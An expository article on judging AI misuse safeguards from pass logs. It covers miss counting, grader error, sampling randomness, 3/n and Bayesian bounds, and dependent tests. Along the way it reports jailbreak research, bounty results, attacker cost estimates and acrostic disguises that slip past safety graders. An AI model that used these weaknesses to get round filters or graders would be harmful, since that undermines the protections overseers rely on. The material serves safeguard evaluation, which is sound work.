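# Interpreting Historical Pass Logs as Evidence That a Safety Control Is Robust

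## Pass logs and the claim they are used to support

A pass log is a dated record of the times a safety control worked, such as when a language model refused to help with a weapon, a filter blocked an attack, or a scripted test found no failures. Companies that build and run AI systems keep these logs, and both they and outside assessors cite them as evidence that a control is robust. The evidence may appear on a company's website or in a formal safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In both cases, the company or assessor is using the control's past performance to predict how it will perform in the future, often against people who are trying to defeat it.

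Nobody has settled how to infer from pass logs that a safety control is robust. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. Engineers who certify reactor protection systems and other safety equipment have worked on part of the problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

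### Terms

A safety control is a mechanism meant to prevent a harmful output or action. In AI systems, the usual controls are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and filters, which are separate programs that inspect what a user sends or what the model is about to return. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "misuse safeguards" to mean technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

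A demand is one occasion on which the control should act. The term comes from industrial safety, where a shutdown valve may sit idle for months until the pressure rises. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the standard measure for such equipment as the average probability that the item cannot perform its safety function if a demand occurs. For a misuse filter, every harmful request that reaches it is a demand, but a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, is not.

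A pass is a demand on which the record shows the control working. A miss is a demand on which the control should have acted and did not, whether or not anyone noticed. Because a pass depends only on what was recorded, the same demand can be both a pass and a miss, as when the log shows a tick but a harmful answer went out.

The failure probability is the chance of a miss on a demand drawn from a stated population of demands. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum, for the simple case of a system that always responds to the same input in the same way. Let $P(x)$ be the share of demand $x$ in the population, and let $m(x)$ be 1 if the control misses $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then

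$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x).$$

Reliability engineers call the distribution $P$ the operational profile, and the failure probability depends on it as much as on the control. Suppose a filter catches every plainly worded harmful request and half of the oddly worded ones. The failure probability is 0.5% if 1% of demands are oddly worded and 25% if half of them are, even though the filter is the same. A failure probability is therefore incomplete without the population it applies to. GovAI concludes that developers should report on safeguards for each major deployment and not once per model, since the same model may run behind different safeguards on different platforms.

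In an invented example, a chat service has a misuse filter that has logged 10,000 blocked attempts over six months of live traffic. The operator has also run 3,000 scripted attacks against the filter, and it blocked all of them. The operator reports both counts honestly and tells customers that the filter "stops attacks reliably".

### Three kinds of log

The 10,000 blocks come from a log of live traffic that adds an entry when the filter acts. An attack that the filter lets through leaves no entry unless someone later discovers the harm and traces it back. The 10,000 blocks are therefore equally compatible with ten misses, a failure probability of about 0.1%, and with ten thousand misses, a failure probability of 50%.

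A block does not prove that there was a demand, either, because filters also stop harmless messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new filter, run in the background on real traffic at the AI developer Anthropic, flagged 0.05% of it, against a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. The paper presents the fall as an improvement, on the view that most traffic is innocent and a flag usually inconveniences a legitimate user. The chat service's operator counts the same kind of event as a success. The count alone does not show which view is right for a given flag. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with driverless cars. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad follows, the safe outcome does not show that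 braking was necessary.

Scripted tests avoid much of this problem. The operator knows how many tests were run and what the right outcome of each was, so the log can record misses. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a set of security tests for software that connects models to outside tools, classifies a time-out or a failed set-up as inconclusive rather than as a prevented attack. If 200 of the operator's 3,000 clean results were time-outs, only 2,800 count as passes. A filter that blocked every message would pass all 3,000 tests, so a pass log also needs a count of harmless messages wrongly blocked.

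The larger gap in a scripted log is whatever the script leaves out. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the industry consortium MLCommons put 264 harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse). Across all the models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. An assessor who had only the results for the plain requests would have had no sign of the rise. The jailbreak results are limited too, because the test covers only known types of attack, each sent as a single text message, and the attacker can't try again after seeing the first answer. The average also hides differences between models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, and the benchmark's designers are not sure why. Those models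 may be robust to the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests.

Red-team and bug-bounty records come from people or programs engaged to find ways a control fails. These attackers can learn as they go, so their records are more informative about determined misuse than those of a scripted test. The scoring rule and who took part affect what the record leaves out. In a two-month programme run by Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an attempt counted as a successful universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI (2026) limits its current biology bounty to universal jailbreaks against one predefined challenge, with smaller awards for partial wins at the company's discretion. Under such rules, a record of no full awards does not rule out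 narrower failures, even many of them.

The results in a pass log also depend on who takes part. A later public challenge to Anthropic's safeguards drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in a week of February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams won bounties, and that one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. If that team had not taken part, the record might have shown no universal jailbreak, even though the safeguards were the same.

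### Three meanings of "robust"

"Robust" can mean at least three things, and so can the operator's "reliably".

"Robust" can mean that the control has a low probability of failing on the ordinary mix of harmful requests that the service's users send. Past frequency is decent evidence for this claim because the claim is about frequency. If the operator could show that the control missed very few harmful requests while making the 10,000 blocks, the live log would support the claim rather well.

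It can also mean that the control is hard for a determined attacker to defeat. How often the control fails in ordinary use is a poor guide to this, because the attacker chooses the demands placed on it. Zhao recalls an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that ordinary use would trigger roughly once in 5,000 years. An engineer worried about breakdowns can leave such faults alone, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it immediately and repeatedly.

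This second claim is naturally measured in effort or money. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use red teaming to estimate how much work a malicious actor would need to get past the safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost in dollars. The nonprofit ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four leading models and worked out what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, but they write that even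 this result "is not a certificate of safety".

Finally, "robust" can mean no serious failure at all, which is far more demanding than a low failure probability. Listeners tend to understand the word this way when the harm in question is a biological weapon. Suppose the chat service's filter misses only one demand in 10,000, and the service still receives 20,000 demands a year. The operator should expect two misses a year. If the misses are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 14%. The filter is reliable in the frequency sense, but it will very probably fail at least once this year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single miss can do.

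One of Anthropic's own records shows how much these meanings can differ. Red-teamers sent about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They found five high-risk vulnerabilities, or about one per 114,000 queries. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No single attack got answers to all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. As a frequency, this is an excellent result, though red-team queries don't represent ordinary use and many queries can exploit the same vulnerability. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The effort they needed supports a claim that the filter is hard to defeat, but not a claim that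 it has no serious failure. The final version went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, which is a better record of the same type.

### The argument, premise by premise

Between the operator's log and the operator's claim there are five premises. Written out, with the way each can fail, they are:

1. *The entries are correct, and misses would appear.* This fails if the log credits the filter with blocks of harmless messages or with refusals that something else produced, or if nobody looks for misses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a filter's own blocks from the refusals of the model behind it. The filter's share of the refusals credited to it was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on how they set up the test.
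2. *There are enough independent entries.* This fails if the log is short for the claim it has to carry, or if many entries repeat one another. Should 10,000 blocks come from forty persistent users with one trick each, they may tell the operator little more than forty blocks would. Small departures from independence can matter a great deal, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Even 3,000 fully independent passes would only put an upper bound on the failure probability, and that bound is above zero.
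3. *The cases tried would have exposed a weakness if there was one.* This fails if the 3,000 scripted attacks are ones that the filter's designers already had in front of them, or if they leave out a language or a type of request that real users bring.
4. *Attackers will not do better by adapting.* This fails as soon as somebody watches how the filter responds and revises the attack. FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker; for some models, real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.
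5. *The control and its demands have not changed since.* This fails when the operator updates the model or the filter, or when the service attracts different users. It can also fail with the filter untouched, because new jailbreaks appear and, as the AI Security Institute expects, more people try them.

Different claims need different premises. An operator who claims only a low failure probability on ordinary demands does not need the premise about adaptation, as long as determined attackers are a small and steady part of the traffic. A claim about how much effort or money an attack would take does require that premise. Even if all five premises hold, a claim of no serious failure does not follow, because a control with a small failure probability can produce a finite record without a miss and still miss over enough demands.

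Zhao's account of software reliability covers four of the five premises. Zhao warns that a test profile unlike real use can bias the estimate, that errors in judging outcomes create false precision, that dependence reduces the information in a sample, and that a change in the system or its surroundings can invalidate the claim. The account omits adaptation because Zhao deliberately treats security as a separate argument. An operator who borrows the statistics of reactor protection systems therefore has to find evidence for the premise about adaptation elsewhere.

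Strength in one premise also does not make up for weakness in another. Zhao writes that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge. If the chat service's filter runs for another six months and logs another 10,000 blocks, the operator has a longer and more recent log, but it still omits the attacks that the filter let through.

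## Whether the log counts real successes

The chat service's live log is missing two things, one of which is the attacks that its filter let through. Each message is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either blocks or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Message | Filter | In a log of blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | harmful | blocks | yes |
| False alarm | harmless | blocks | yes |
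| Correct allow | harmless | allows | no |
| Miss | harmful | allows | no |

A log of blocks includes correct blocks and false alarms but not misses, so it can't give the share of harmful requests that the filter stopped. The operator's log would show the same 10,000 blocks in each of the following cases. If all the blocks were correct, the filter stopped 100% of harmful requests with no misses over the six months, or 95.2% with 500 misses (10,000 out of 10,500). If 3,000 of the blocks were false alarms and there were 500 misses, it stopped 93.3% (7,000 out of 7,500).

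The operator could look for misses by reading allowed messages, but this is slow. If the service handled ten million messages in the six months, 500 misses would be about one in 20,000 allowed messages, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 61% chance of finding none. Looking for misses with targeted audits or planted test messages takes less work.

### Whether a block prevented anything

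Counting a block as a success requires judging what would have happened without it. A misuse filter's block prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer. The model might have refused anyway, as it sometimes did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, or produced something useless. An operator who claims that the filter works has to know whether the model would have refused without it, because a more compliant model placed behind the filter later would refuse less often. This matters less if the operator claims only that the service as a whole doesn't give harmful answers, since either part can do the refusing.

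Salako and Muhammad set out a procedure for this judgement in their study of driverless cars. A safety monitor repeatedly checks the car's planned path and either allows the plan or intervenes. The assessor sets a rule in advance that intervening was right if carrying on would have broken a stated safety condition, then applies it without looking at the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the plan, the assessor can usually judge that decision from recorded data on what happened next. If it intervened, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, typically by simulation and sometimes with a model of how other road users would have reacted.

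Two entries in Salako and Muhammad's invented sample log record interventions at nearly the same speed, with another object about 23 metres away and the gap closing at a little over 7 metres per second. One counts as a correct intervention and the other as a false alarm. The readings alone give little basis for telling them apart. The reconstruction determines the label, and it depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge this dependence, and their statistics assume that the labels are right.

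Blocked messages are easier to check in a chat service, because the operator can run them through the model with the filter switched off, inside a closed system, and grade the answers. This recovers the next answer but not the rest of the conversation, since a user who received half of what they wanted might have asked a follow-up question. Allowed messages need no reconstruction because the model's answers were actually sent, so someone only needs to read those answers.

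### Failures of unknown type

Most of the driverless-car study concerns a subtler gap, where the log records errors but not whether each one was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad analyse such logs with conservative Bayesian inference, which computes the lowest confidence justified by the evidence and a few stated prior beliefs. They find that the method can still give dangerously optimistic answers when the data are this coarse.

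In one example, an assessor wants 95% confidence that the monitor's error rate, counting both misses and false alarms, is below a given bound. Before seeing any driving data, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is no more than about one in nine billion, and certain that neither type of error is rarer than one in $10^{15}$. The monitor makes about $9\times10^{11}$ decisions without an error, enough to reach 95% confidence, but then makes one error and the assessor's confidence falls. An assessor who knows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm needs about $10^{13}$ further error-free decisions to get back to 95%, while one whose log records only "error" calculates a figure roughly a thousand times smaller.

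An assessor who knows whether an error was a miss or a false alarm can end up less confident in a monitor than one who knows only that an error occurred, because the type of error can itself be a reason for doubt. The assessor's prior beliefs allow for a good monitor to miss almost never, with nearly all of its rare errors being false alarms. If good monitors are like that, a miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who doesn't know the type can't reason this way, because a good monitor makes errors of some kind far more often than it misses. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each type separately, one error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

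If a log doesn't record whether some errors were misses or false alarms, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every way of dividing those errors between the two types and use the lowest result. With two such errors, the possible divisions are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

The thousandfold gap depends on the illustrative targets Salako and Muhammad chose for a car, so that figure should not be applied to a chat filter. When the log contains no errors, the two assessors reach the same answer, so the problem doesn't affect the operator's 3,000 clean tests. It would appear with the first failure, when it may be too late to start recording types.

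### Graders that miss failures

In the scripted tests, the operator knows that every input was an attack, but each response still has to be graded as harmful or harmless. With thousands of responses, the grader is usually another language model. If it overlooks a harmful response, the log records a pass where the control failed.

Vets have the same difficulty when they try to show that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, and perfect tests don't exist. All the methods Stevenson (2021) lists for this task in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* therefore allow for a test that misses some infected animals.

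The correction is simple when nothing has tested positive. Let $p$ be the control's failure probability and $s$ the share of real failures that the grader notices. Each test then enters the log as a failure with probability $ps$. If the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them record no failure is

$$(1-ps)^n.$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*, which also allows for healthy animals that test positive. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean log would still have a 5% chance of occurring, and it comes to approximately

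$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With a perfect grader, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n, a rule the next section derives. For 3,000 clean tests, that bound is 0.1%. If the grader notices only 80% of failures, the bound rises slightly, to 0.125%.

But 80% may be too optimistic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated safety graders on four language models' answers to Chinese-language requests. When the researchers disguised the requests in various ways, the best grader caught 64% of the unsafe answers and the worst caught 23%. With those shares in the formula, the operator's 0.1% becomes 0.16% and 0.43%, respectively. Either bound is still usable if the operator knows which one applies.

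Averages like these hide the worst cases. For two of the 21 disguises, both based on acrostics, all seven graders missed most of the unsafe answers. On one of the two, catch rates ranged from 0.67% to 13.81%. These two disguises also drew unsafe answers most often, at 91% and 70% on average. At a catch rate of 0.67%, 3,000 clean tests using that disguise would only show that the failure probability is below about 15%.

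If the grader never notices a certain type of failure, no bound exists at all. Suppose failures come in several types, where type $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and the grader notices a share $s_i$ of it. A clean log limits only the sum

$$\sum_i p_i s_i,$$

and a type with $s_i = 0$ drops out of that sum whatever its probability. Every one of the operator's 3,000 attacks could have produced a failure of that type and the log would still show 3,000 passes. Running 30,000 tests instead would change nothing. Nor does it help to divide by an average $s$ measured on a set of examples from which that type was absent. The arithmetic looks careful and the answer is still wrong.

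A high $s$ alone does not make a grader good, because a grader that flags every answer as unsafe also catches every unsafe one. PolyGuard, one of the seven graders, wrongly flagged 69% of the safe answers to disguised requests, and nearly all of them for three of the disguises. An operator using such a grader will have a long list of recorded failures to check by hand, and may discard real failures along with the false alarms.

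Some of the disagreement in the Chinese study is about policy. In one example, a model faithfully translated a French sentence that praises smoking when asked to, and one grader called the result safe. The study counts this as a grader error because its rules treat a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful, but many people would agree with the grader. The study's labels came mostly from agreement among large language models, with three human experts checking samples, so its catch rates measure agreement with that process and those rules.

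Giving the grader the right policy may not solve this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the graders seldom changed their verdicts when given a safety definition that differed from the one they already tended to apply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A catch rate measured on violent content is therefore weak evidence about a control meant to stop bad financial advice.

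Graders also err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with more than 6,000 human labels on responses to attacks and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The paper mainly criticises graders for calling harmless responses harmful, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. The study can't show that a clean log is safe from grader error, because its human raters saw only responses that a fifth grader had already flagged as harmful. Labelling the rest would have used up the budget. Any harmful responses the fifth grader missed are therefore absent from the data, just as the filter's misses are absent from a log of blocks.

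### Passes that depend on luck

Even with a perfect grader, a single recorded pass may not mean that the control handles that input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. Four fairly small open models answered 876 plainly harmful requests 20 times each, with different random seeds and settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

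Part of that is an artefact of using three labels. The average share of requests with a changing label fell from 25% to 11% when Larsen merged partial help with refusals, and to 18% when Larsen counted it as full help. The grader also adds some noise. For one model, 154 requests each drew five word-for-word identical answers at the lowest temperature, but the grader still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. For another model, this happened with only one request in 643.

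The variation also depends on the type of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen studied most closely, most of the requests for copyrighted text got unstable labels, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Responses seem to vary where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear, which may be good news for controls against more flagrant misuse. Larsen did not test larger models or disguised requests, though, so it is unclear how widely this pattern holds.

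With Llama 3.1 8B, a single test gave the same label as the majority of repeated tests 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature one. These figures overstate how reliably a single test finds misses. A request that gets a harmful answer in eight of 20 runs and a refusal in the other 12 has "refusal" as its majority label, but a user who keeps asking will soon get the harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 20% of the time, a single test will pass 80% of the time, three tests in a row will all pass about half the time, and ten will all pass about 11% of the time.

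How much a model's randomness weakens a pass log as evidence depends on the claim. In Zhao's formula for the failure probability, $m(x)$ was either 0 or 1. If the model's response to the same input can vary, $m(x)$ becomes the probability of a miss on input $x$, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the sum is calculated the same way. An operator who draws 3,000 requests at random from the relevant population can therefore get a fair estimate of the average miss probability by running each request only once, at the live service's settings.

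Logged passes are unreliable evidence when the operator declares a jailbreak fixed after one pass, or runs the tests at temperature zero while the live service runs at temperature one. They are also unreliable when the operator reruns failed tests and keeps the second result, a common habit with flaky software tests. With one rerun allowed, a request that fails 20% of the time is logged as a failure only 4% of the time.

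### What an entry needs to contain

An assessor who receives the log a year later can check for these problems only if the entries are detailed enough. Seven fields cover most of what they need.

- **Version.** The exact version of the control and of the model behind it. Without both, nobody can tell which system earned the pass.
- **Configuration.** Temperature, random seed, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), output limit and any other filters that were running. Larsen publishes a list of this kind, down to the version of the software that ran the models.
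- **Input.** The whole of what the control received, including earlier messages in the conversation. The counterfactual judgement is impossible without it. In an American road trial that Salako and Muhammad describe, the cars recorded sensor data and video continuously, and analysts later went back to add the weather, the lighting and the shape of the road.
- **Full response.** A verdict alone can't be graded again under a different policy. With the smoking translation in front of them, an assessor can disagree with the label.
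- **Grader.** Who or what graded the response, with which instructions and settings, and the grader's raw output as well as the final label. Yang and colleagues publish both for each of their seven graders, along with a mark for outputs that they couldn't turn into a label. On the disguised requests one grader produced 625 of those. They also counted three empty responses as safe, which hardly matters among 37,660 records. Under the same rule, a model that crashed on every request would have a perfect safety record.
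- **Date.** When the test ran or the message arrived, and when the grading took place if that was later.
- **Source of the case.** Whether the input came from a live user, a script or a red team, and what kind of harm or attack it represents. Larsen's processed data had an empty field for the type of harm, so the categories had to come from keyword searches afterwards, and 292 of the 876 requests matched no keyword.

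Recording all of this for every message may not be practical, as Salako and Muhammad acknowledge for cars. The chat service could keep full entries for its blocks and scripted tests, plus a random sample of the messages the filter allowed. The sample will contain few misses, perhaps none, but without it the log has no entries from the two table rows that a log of blocks leaves out.

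## How much confidence a run without failures gives

Even if the graders were right and the chat service's filter stopped all 3,000 scripted attacks, it may still miss some future attacks, because a filter with a small failure probability can pass every test by luck. The operator can calculate how large this probability could be before such luck becomes implausible. The calculation requires the number of demands as well as the number of passes, so it works for the 3,000 scripted tests but not for the 10,000 blocks in the live log.

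### The 3/n bound

Suppose each test has the same probability $p$ of a miss, and the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ tests all pass is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the failure probability $p$ were 1%, the chance of 3,000 tests without a failure would be less than one in a trillion. If $p$ were 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%, and if $p$ were 0.01%, about 74%. The operator's log therefore nearly rules out a failure probability of 1% but provides hardly any evidence against one of 0.01%.

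For the 95% upper bound, setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1%. An operator who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6 and gets 0.15%.

The same rule gives the number of tests that a claim requires. A claim of at most one miss in 10,000 demands requires about 30,000 clean tests, and a claim of at most one in a million requires about three million. One target for a protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was a failure probability of $10^{-4}$. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, put the number of test demands needed for 99% confidence in that figure at between 10,000 and 100,000, and the rule gives 46,000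 at that confidence level.

If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the operator would need roughly 1,750 more tests without a failure to bring it back to 0.1%. This assumes the filter stays the same. If the operator repairs it, the earlier passes may no longer count.

The 95% means that a filter with a failure probability above 0.1% would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this log. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the filter's failure probability is below 0.1%. To work out that chance, the operator also needs an estimate of how reliable the filter was likely to be, made without using the test results.

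### Expected misses at scale

A bound of 0.1% sounds small until someone multiplies it by the number of demands. If $Q$ is the number of demands the control will meet, the expected number of misses is

$$Q \times p.$$

The operator's bound allows 20 misses a year if there are 20,000 harmful requests, and 10,000 misses if there are ten million. A year with 20,000 independent harmful requests has a better-than-even chance of no misses only if the failure probability is below about 0.0035%. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take about 86,000 tests without a failure.

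Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used this multiplication to compare four language models on 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. In a conventional test, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero, the models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature. Every model produced some failures, and each had fewer prompts with a perfect record than in the conventional test.

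For two of the models, Broadwater converted the failure rates into expected incidents per 100,000 queries. If only harmful answers count as failures, Google's Gemma 3N E4B would produce 5,361 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would produce 1,262, a ratio of about four to one. Adding answers in which the model merely failed to refuse raises the figures to 19,504 and 1,715, or eleven to one. If gibberish also counts, the GPT-OSS figure rises to 7,821 and the ratio falls to two and a half to one. An operator making a claim about misuse would presumably exclude gibberish, since a garbled answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but a hospital might well include it.

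These are small open models without a separate filter, so their rates should not be applied to a guarded commercial service. The 100,000 also refers to queries like the 90 prompts, which all came from risk categories. Multiplying the rates by a service's whole traffic, including harmless requests, would greatly overstate the number of misses.

Broadwater lists independence between answers as one of the assumptions, but the expected number of misses doesn't depend on it, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. Independence affects how the misses are spread over time. A service with an expected 20 misses a year might get one or two a month, or none for eleven months and then 20 in an afternoon, when one user finds a wording that works and keeps using it.

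### Adding what the operator already knew

The 3/n bound uses only the test results. A filter built by an experienced team and checked in other ways gets the same bound as one written in a hurry, if both pass the same tests. Bayesian inference lets the assessor account for the difference in a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of $p$. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

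But nobody has a well-founded probability for every possible value of $p$. Assessors commonly pick a convenient prior that looks plausible, and when a log has few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the extra assumptions that such a prior adds can make the conclusion dangerously unsound. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs only a few well-supported beliefs and reports the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them.

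In the simplest version the assessor states one belief, that with probability $\theta$ the control meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, so that $p \le \varepsilon$. The claim to be supported is a weaker one, $p \le b$, where $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ passes and no misses, the least confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

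The worst-case prior allows only two values of $p$. It gives probability $\theta$ to $p = \varepsilon$ because, among controls that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to produce a clean log. It gives the remaining $1-\theta$ to a value just above $b$ because, among controls that fail the claim, one that only just fails is the most likely to produce a clean log. These choices make good and bad controls as hard to tell apart as the stated belief permits. Using this prior to find the worst case doesn't require believing that $p$ takes one of these two values.

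Suppose the chat operator has 80% prior confidence that the filter misses no more than one demand in 10,000, and wants to claim no more than one in 1,000. So $\theta = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $b = 0.001$. After 1,000 passes, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about 0.905 and $(1-b)^n$ about 0.368, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.905}{0.8 \times 0.905 + 0.2 \times 0.368} \approx 0.91.$$

The 1,000 passes have raised the operator's guaranteed confidence from 80% to about 91%. The starting confidence makes a large difference:

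| Prior confidence $\theta$ | After 1,000 passes | After 3,000 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 62% | about 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% | about 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 91% | 98% | about 1,730 |

The 3/n rule requires about 3,000 passes for the same claim, whatever the operator believed beforehand. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both to make the same decisions, and Zhao and colleagues compare them for driverless cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatal event per 92 million miles. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million if the assessor starts 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if only 10% confident. A conservative method can therefore require less testing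 than the classical one, provided that the prior confidence is justified.

### Where prior confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of earlier systems, built and verified in a similar way, that turned out to meet the goal after long use. The assessor then lowers that figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. For cars, the best source may be a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional means.

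Such a history is hard to assemble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all $k$ of its past uses. An assessor who knows nothing else should expect it to succeed next time with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}.$$

Under this rule, an operator could reach $\theta = 0.8$ with three earlier filters that all met the goal. But to know that each filter met a goal of one miss in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 clean, correctly graded demands per filter, by the 3/n rule. The new filter would also have to resemble the old ones closely, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. An operator who instead picks 0.8 because the team did careful work is assuming the conclusion that the calculation is supposed to test.

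The operator's stated belief also limits what the tests can establish. If it concerns only a goal of 0.01%, no number of passes will support a claim of 0.005%. The belief is compatible with a filter at exactly 0.01%, so the guaranteed confidence in anything better is zero. To claim more, the operator needs separate evidence for a tighter goal.

The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. The two-point prior above is the worst case for a claim about the failure probability, but for other questions, such as the chance that the next 1,000 demands all pass, a different prior gives the lowest answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the first prior for the second question will get an optimistic result while believing it is conservative. With the chat operator's beliefs and 3,000 passes, the reused prior gives an 89.6% chance that the next 1,000 demands all pass. The true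 worst case is 88.3%, so the reused prior slightly overstates the chance in this example.

### When the tests resemble one another

All the figures so far treat the tests as independent. Suppose the operator wrote 100 attack templates and had a program reword each one 30 times, making 3,000 tests. If the filter always treats the 30 rewordings of a template alike, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The bound is then 3/100, or about 3%, which is thirty times the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 tests.

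Real rewordings will fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for groups of similar observations, which divides the sample size by $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 770 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%. The operator can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean log, because every outcome is the same. That takes other data, such as results from an older version of the filter that failed some of the tests.

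Broadwater's data have the same structure, with 9,000 answers per model but only 90 prompts. That is plenty for measuring how often a model fails on those prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about prompts outside the study. If a model had passed all 9,000 runs, the bound on its failure rate for new prompts from the same population would have been nearer 3/90, or 3.3%, than 3/9,000, or 0.03%. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater sensibly computed the margins of error by resampling whole prompts rather than single answers.

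Salako and Zhao build dependence into the calculation with an old statistical model by Klotz. Besides the failure probability $p$, the model has a number $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows straight after another failure. The chance of a clean run becomes

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

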